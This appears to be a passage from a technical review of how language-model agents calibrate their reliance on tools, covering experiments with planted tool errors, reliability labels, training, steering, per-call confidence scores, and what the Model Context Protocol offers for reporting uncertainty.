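In some sciences, the calling agent is unlikely to match the specialist model. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), no language-model agent matches specialised weather models at numerical prediction. The paper recommends keeping the forecast fixed and testing whether the agent helps people use it better, for example when interpreting warnings.

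Protein structure prediction poses the same problem, and a caller can vary the specialist's input to see how its confidence changes. In *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the language model GLM-5.3 did this with AlphaFold 3, which uses related protein sequences to predict how two proteins fit together. The agent changed which sequences AlphaFold received, saw only AlphaFold's output and confidence scores, and finally picked one of the versions it had tried.

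The researchers scored the predictions from 0 to 1 against the real structures, which the agent could not see. On 278 protein interfaces, the best version the agent tried was on average 0.035 better than AlphaFold's default, but the one it picked was only 0.020 better, so it lost 41% of the improvement it had found. When the agent could see the true scores during its search, and the software picked the best version automatically, the gain was 0.059. Relying on confidence scores instead of true scores therefore made the agent worse at both finding good versions and recognising them. The best-version figures are slightly inflated, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

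Uncertainty can also be a reason to investigate a prediction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied five language models that chose experiments in batches, using seven datasets on proteins, reactions and materials. In some runs, the models had a statistical predictor as a tool, which estimated each candidate's result (μ) and the uncertainty of that estimate (σ). One common rule ranks candidates by μ + 2σ. A candidate with a predicted yield of 60 and an uncertainty of 15 scores 90, while one with a predicted yield of 70 and an uncertainty of 5 scores 80. The rule favors the first because it is more likely to have an exceptionally high yield and because testing it would teach the researcher more.

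Without the tool, the models kept choosing candidates similar to those they had already tested, even though 92% of their written reasoning mentioned exploring. With the tool, their choices moved about halfway towards those of statistical methods that seek out uncertain candidates. Removing the list of past results from the prompt, so that the models learned from them only through the tool, moved their choices further in that direction. Neither change reliably improved results, and no configuration beat the best statistical method on average.

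*OSCAgent* (2026), which designs molecules for solar cells, uses uncertainty in the opposite way. Its predictor reports an estimated efficiency and an uncertainty, and the planning model treats promising but uncertain molecules with caution. The predictor was well calibrated on known molecules, with 96.1% of measured efficiencies falling within two standard deviations of the estimate, close to the ideal of about 95.5%. Giving the planner the uncertainty lowered the average uncertainty of its designs by 11.4%. But nobody had made and measured the new molecules, so the planner may only have stayed closer to the molecules the predictor was trained on.

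## What makes calling models rely on tools more accurately?

A remedy for over-reliance can cause under-reliance, so judging it takes two figures: how far it lowers the adoption of wrong replies, and how far it lowers accuracy when the replies are right. Let g be the fall in adoption when the tool is wrong, h the fall in accuracy when the tool is right, and w the share of replies that are wrong. The remedy then raises overall accuracy by at most

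w × g − (1 − w) × h.

The gain may be smaller because an agent that rejects a wrong reply can still answer wrongly. The remedy can help only if w exceeds h / (g + h).

### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models, using the same tools and planted errors as in their main test. The "Compare" instruction was to check the central claim in a reply against what the agent already knew. "Verify" was to make one different follow-up call if the reply conflicted with that knowledge. "Disclose" was to tell the user about conflicting claims and say which one the agent had used. The table shows the change from the plain prompt, in percentage points.

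| Instruction | Tool | Accuracy when the tool is right | Adoption when the tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | Search | −3.3 | −5.3 |
| Compare | Sub-agent | −4.5 | −9.8 |
| Compare | Code executor | +0.2 | −9.0 |
| Verify | Search | −0.1 | −4.0 |
| Verify | Sub-agent | +1.8 | −4.0 |
| Verify | Code executor | +0.1 | −9.8 |
| Disclose | Search | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| Disclose | Sub-agent | −1.8 | −1.0 |
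| Disclose | Code executor | +0.1 | −1.6 |

By the formula, "compare" is worth using with search only if more than 38% of the search results are wrong. "Verify" causes almost no loss of accuracy, probably because it requires extra work only when there is a conflict. But it also helps little when the tool is usually right. If the code executor were wrong 10% of the time, "verify" would raise overall accuracy by about one point.

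The effects of both instructions varied widely between models. Almost all of the accuracy lost under "compare" in search came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5% with correct results, while the other five models changed by less than a point. Qwen3-30B also saw the planted answer in only 204 of 418 runs (49%), compared with about 90% under the plain prompt, so it had probably often answered without searching. For the other five, "compare" lowered adoption slightly more than "verify" did. With the code executor, "verify" cut adoption by 29 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 7 for GPT-5.4-mini, and these reductions were almost exactly swapped under "compare". A developer can't choose between the two instructions without testing them on the model that will use them.

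The test put "verify" at a disadvantage, because a follow-up call could return the same planted error. It also doesn't measure the main purpose of "disclose", which is to warn the user. If the agent gives the wrong answer with a warning, the run still counts as adoption, even though the warning could keep the user from acting on the answer.

### Labels on search results

A tool provider can't control the agent's prompt but can attach information to each result. Yang and colleagues added a source or a reliability label to every corrupted search result. In one version of the test, the prompt also asked the agent to consider the label when choosing its answer. The table shows the average adoption rates of the six models.

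| Label | Adoption with the instruction | Adoption without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.4% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| Reliability low | 70.3% | 73.8% |
| Reliability high | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| Wikipedia | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| Reuters | 72.2% | 75.2% |
| Reddit | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| X | 71.1% | 74.9% |

Without the instruction, no label had a clear effect. With it, agents adopted 71.5% of the planted answers labelled 0.10 and 73.7% of those labelled 0.95, a difference that could be due to chance given how many comparisons the researchers made. The difference between "low" and "high" was larger and statistically significant. It came from the "low" label reducing adoption, since adoption with "high" was about the same as with no label.

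These effects are far smaller than the labels should have produced. The six models could answer about half of the questions without searching, but they gave up about two-thirds of those correct answers when shown unlabelled results. An agent that took the 0.10 label literally would have kept nearly all of its correct answers, cutting adoption by roughly 35 points. On the other questions, a result with a one-in-ten chance of being right might still have been the agent's best guess, but it should have come with a warning.

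Part of the explanation may be that every result in a run had the same label. The prompt asked agents to consider each result's reliability when choosing an answer, but the labels gave them no reason to prefer one result to another. Yang and colleagues suggest that search providers adopt low and high labels, but they attached labels only to wrong results. Judging their suggestion also requires measuring whether a "low" label makes agents discard correct results.

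Models without search tools also make weak use of reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site had given a different figure, and asked again. How much a model revised its answer was almost unrelated to the site's reliability and depended about twice as much on the site's popularity. Newer and larger models did no better. The models had to judge each site's reliability themselves, and asking them to rate it before answering helped somewhat. Yang and colleagues' agents were given the rating, so ignorance of the source can't explain why they mostly disregarded it.

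A label can also change how a model rates an answer without changing what the model does. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that models rated the same answer 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to them rather than to another model. But in a matched test, all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer under either attribution. Direct advice had a much larger effect. When three models navigated a map, misleading directions lowered two models' success rates by 19 and 14 percentage points, even though the whole map was visible.

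### Training and steering

Changing the model itself did not work much better. Yang and colleagues trained three open models in four ways. The first two methods trained the model to imitate successful runs. One used only runs with correct search results, and the other added 64 runs in which an agent had resisted a planted error. The third, DPO, trained the model to prefer the response that resisted the error in pairs of responses to the same corrupted result. The fourth, GRPO, rewarded right answers whether the search results were correct or corrupted. Each cell gives the change in accuracy with correct results, then the change in adoption, in percentage points.

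| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Imitation with resistance | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only DPO lowered adoption in all three models, and in two of them the change was small enough to be due to chance. Imitation made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures. All the examples came from Qwen models, so GPT-OSS-20B may have picked up other Qwen behaviors along with the intended one. Another method trained the smaller Gemma 4 12B on a teacher model's probabilities. This cut accuracy with correct results from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0% and slightly raised adoption.

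These were small training runs, with a few hundred examples each, so they don't show that training can't work. The GRPO reward also gave no credit for expressing doubt, so a model that didn't know the answer and had only corrupted results would have lost nothing by repeating the planted answer. The rewards that Xuan and colleagues used for search agents, and Gan and colleagues for X-ray tools, also scored a stated probability, and in both cases the models got better at judging when to rely on their tools.

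Yang and colleagues also tried to make the models use the internal signs of error described earlier. Their classifiers, or probes, had separated correct from corrupted code-executor results even though the model accepted the result in every run. The researchers computed the average difference between a model's activations after corrupted and after correct results, then added a multiple of this difference to the activations as the model wrote.

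On 100 new problems, a small addition lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with corrupted results from 23% to 29%, while its accuracy with correct results stayed at 100%. The same setting lowered Gemma 4 31B's adoption from 28% to 25%, but also lowered its accuracy with corrupted results from 17% to 7%. Adding four times as much brought Qwen3-30B's adoption down to 3% but mostly stopped the model from working, since it then answered only 10% of problems correctly when the tool was right.

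The probes were trained on arithmetic errors, which these models can often detect by doing the calculation themselves. A language model that can't diagnose a leaf may have no internal signal that the classifier's diagnosis is wrong, so a probe might not detect the error.

### A score for each call

A developer can also warn the agent in text instead of changing its activations. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) had a second, smaller model score each tool call an agent made, and returned the score to the agent with the tool's result. The scoring model reads the agent's context, the tool's description and the proposed call. The software computes the score from the probabilities that this model assigns to text it is given, without having it write a long response. This takes about 0.16 seconds.

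The method combines several scores. The *verdict* is the probability that the scoring model gives to "yes" when asked whether the call is correct. *Teacher forcing* uses the probability it gives to the values in the call. This can favour common values whatever the user asked for, so a third score, *request-PMI*, corrects for it:

ln P(value | context with the request) − ln P(value | context without the request).

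Suppose an agent calls a sprayer with a dose of 35 millilitres. If the scoring model assigns "35" a probability of 0.60 with the gardener's message and 0.02 without it, the score is ln(0.60/0.02), or about 3.4. If the agent had instead used a default dose of 50, with a probability of 0.10 with the message and 0.20 without it, the score would be about −0.7. The message made 50 less likely, which suggests that the agent ignored the message.

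Reading a scoring model's verdict from its probabilities worked better than asking the same model to state its confidence as a number. The verdict's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.18 higher on five of six sets of tasks. Its average advantage over the agent's own stated confidence was only 0.02, but on hard programming problems a larger scoring model's verdict reached an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's confidence. Asking the agent to repeat its call helped little, because 94% to 96% of repeated calls were identical.

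Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the scores improved the agent's work. The NL2BASH tasks required shell commands, and the AppWorld tasks required Python code that operated simulated apps. The table shows the share of tasks that the same agent completed.

| Added to each tool result | NL2BASH (193 tasks) | AppWorld (417 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| Notice of an audit, without a number | 38.9% | – |
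| Random number from 0 to 1 | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| Verdict | 43.0% | – |
| Request-PMI | 47.2% | – |
| Teacher forcing | 49.7% | – |
| Combined score | 51.8% | 73.1% |

On NL2BASH, the agent completed 29 tasks with the combined score that it had failed without it, and failed 6 that it had previously completed. The score clearly beat the random numbers there. On AppWorld, the agent gained 100 tasks and lost 43, but random numbers did just as well, so AppWorld would look like the stronger result only without that control.

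The difference seems to depend on how the tasks fail. Faulty Python code in AppWorld usually produced an error message, so the agent already had information about what was wrong, and any number may have been enough to make it recheck its work. In a set of published NL2BASH runs, half of the wrong steps produced no error message. The combined score also predicted success somewhat on NL2BASH (AUROC 0.64), but no better than chance on AppWorld.

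The random control is imperfect because the random numbers varied about twice as much as the real scores, so the agent may have reacted to their spread as well as to their lack of meaning. Another test avoided this problem by attaching the real scores to the wrong calls. Two agents reviewed single calls that they could check only against the tool's description, and correctly placed scores helped both more than misplaced ones. When agents could recompute a value or reread a real result, the scores added nothing to an ordinary second look.

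Developers also need some labelled examples before they can use the method. In some settings a high teacher-forcing score is a sign of error, because the most natural-looking value is the wrong one. A developer who assumed that a high score meant a correct call would then tell the agent to trust the calls most likely to be wrong.

### Why the scores helped more than the labels

The two studies measured different outcomes with different agents, so no single cause can explain the contrast. But the scores had advantages over Yang and colleagues' labels. They changed from step to step, so the agent could tell which step to doubt, whereas the labels were the same on every result. The agent could also respond to a low score by rewriting a faulty shell command and running it again, which gave a new and accurate result. In Yang and colleagues' test, an agent that distrusted a search result could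 only rely on its memory or search again, which might return the same planted answer.

The most important difference is that the labels described the tool's reply, while Zhao and colleagues' scores described the agent's request, and the scoring model never saw the reply. In Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, Xu and colleagues also scored the request rather than the reply, using a model's confidence in its own code. Neither method would help much when an agent sends a leaf classifier the right photograph and the classifier misdiagnoses it. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to actions that a reader can judge from the call and its context.

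*Proxy Confidence* is therefore good evidence that agents can use a number, but not that they would benefit as much from a number that a learned tool gives about its own answer. The closest evidence on that point is Shi and colleagues' finding that passing on an uncertainty signal reduced the receiving model's overconfidence.

### What a tool could return besides an answer

A classifier that returns only "early blight" gives the agent very little information for judging whether to trust that label. The table lists five things a tool could add and what the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol provides for each.

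| Addition | What the caller could do with it | Provision in the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability | Compare it with a threshold | No standard field, but a tool can define one |
| Alternative answers | Rescale them if a test rules one out | No standard field, but a tool can define one |
| Model version | Start a new track record when it changes | Server's name and version only |
| Tested input range | Use another tool for other inputs | Free text in the tool's description |
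| Refusal | Get a better input or use another tool | Error result, or a request for more input |

Developers could add most of these today. A tool may return structured data in any form and publish a schema for it. The leaf classifier's schema could require a label, a probability, a list of alternatives and a version number. The agent's software could then use the schema to check that the probability is a number between 0 and 1, but not that it is calibrated.

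The Model Context Protocol's existing fields are easy to misread. A piece of content can carry a "priority" from 0 to 1, which looks like a confidence score but indicates how important the data is, according to the protocol's Python documentation. Tools can also have four standard hints, none of which concerns accuracy. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, they describe whether a tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world.

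Refusal has the best experimental support of the five, because Kraishan's agents detected explicit failures far more often than silent ones. The leaf classifier could reject a blurred photograph with an error message. The protocol also lets a tool pause a call and request more input, so the classifier could instead prompt the gardener for a sharper picture. However, a tool that declines doubtful cases will also decline some that it would have got right.

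A stated input range could have helped in the original leaf example, if the tool's description had included a list of the diseases it could recognise and a note that it didn't cover nutrient deficiencies. Developers can easily provide this information, but agents might not act on it, and Yang and colleagues' results for labels are not encouraging.

Version numbers are a limited guide to which model a tool is running. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that servers identify themselves in every result, but the Python documentation calls this identity self-reported, unverified and suitable only for display, logging and debugging. It also identifies the server rather than the model behind it, so a provider could replace the model without changing the reported identity.

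Any information that a tool gives about itself raises the same problem. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the Model Context Protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a hint "knowing that it's not trustable", and the specification tells clients to distrust hints from servers they don't trust. If the information is a probability, a caller with checked outcomes can partly solve the problem by measuring the tool's calibration and correcting its probabilities. The protocol's developers are still discussing whether to allow annotations on individual results. According to Model Context Protocol, the group studying this can make recommendations but not decisions. Until a standard field exists, a developer who runs both the tool and the agent can try a private one, though other people's software will ignore it.

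*MARC* (c4tz, 2026) is a more complete proposal. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Under the proposal, a system would report a low, medium or high confidence band, what the band refers to, and the main source of uncertainty, such as missing evidence or a limit on the system's ability. The proposal also has separate codes for declining and for passing a case to a person. *MARC* warns that one system's "high" may not mean the same as another's unless both publish their thresholds and calibration. It reports no experiments and was due to expire in November 2026.

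A tool could also return its track record as counts, such as 18 right answers out of 20, which show how much evidence supports a figure of 90%. But language models may not give such counts the right weight. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the results of coin tosses and then measured how much new tosses changed their estimates. A summary of 64 tosses should count for as much as 64 new ones, but it counted for between 9 and 151, depending on the model. When a model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning, the summary counted for between 58 and 67. Coin tosses are much simpler than a tool's record, but the result suggests having the agent write out the counts before it uses them, or leaving the calculation to ordinary software.
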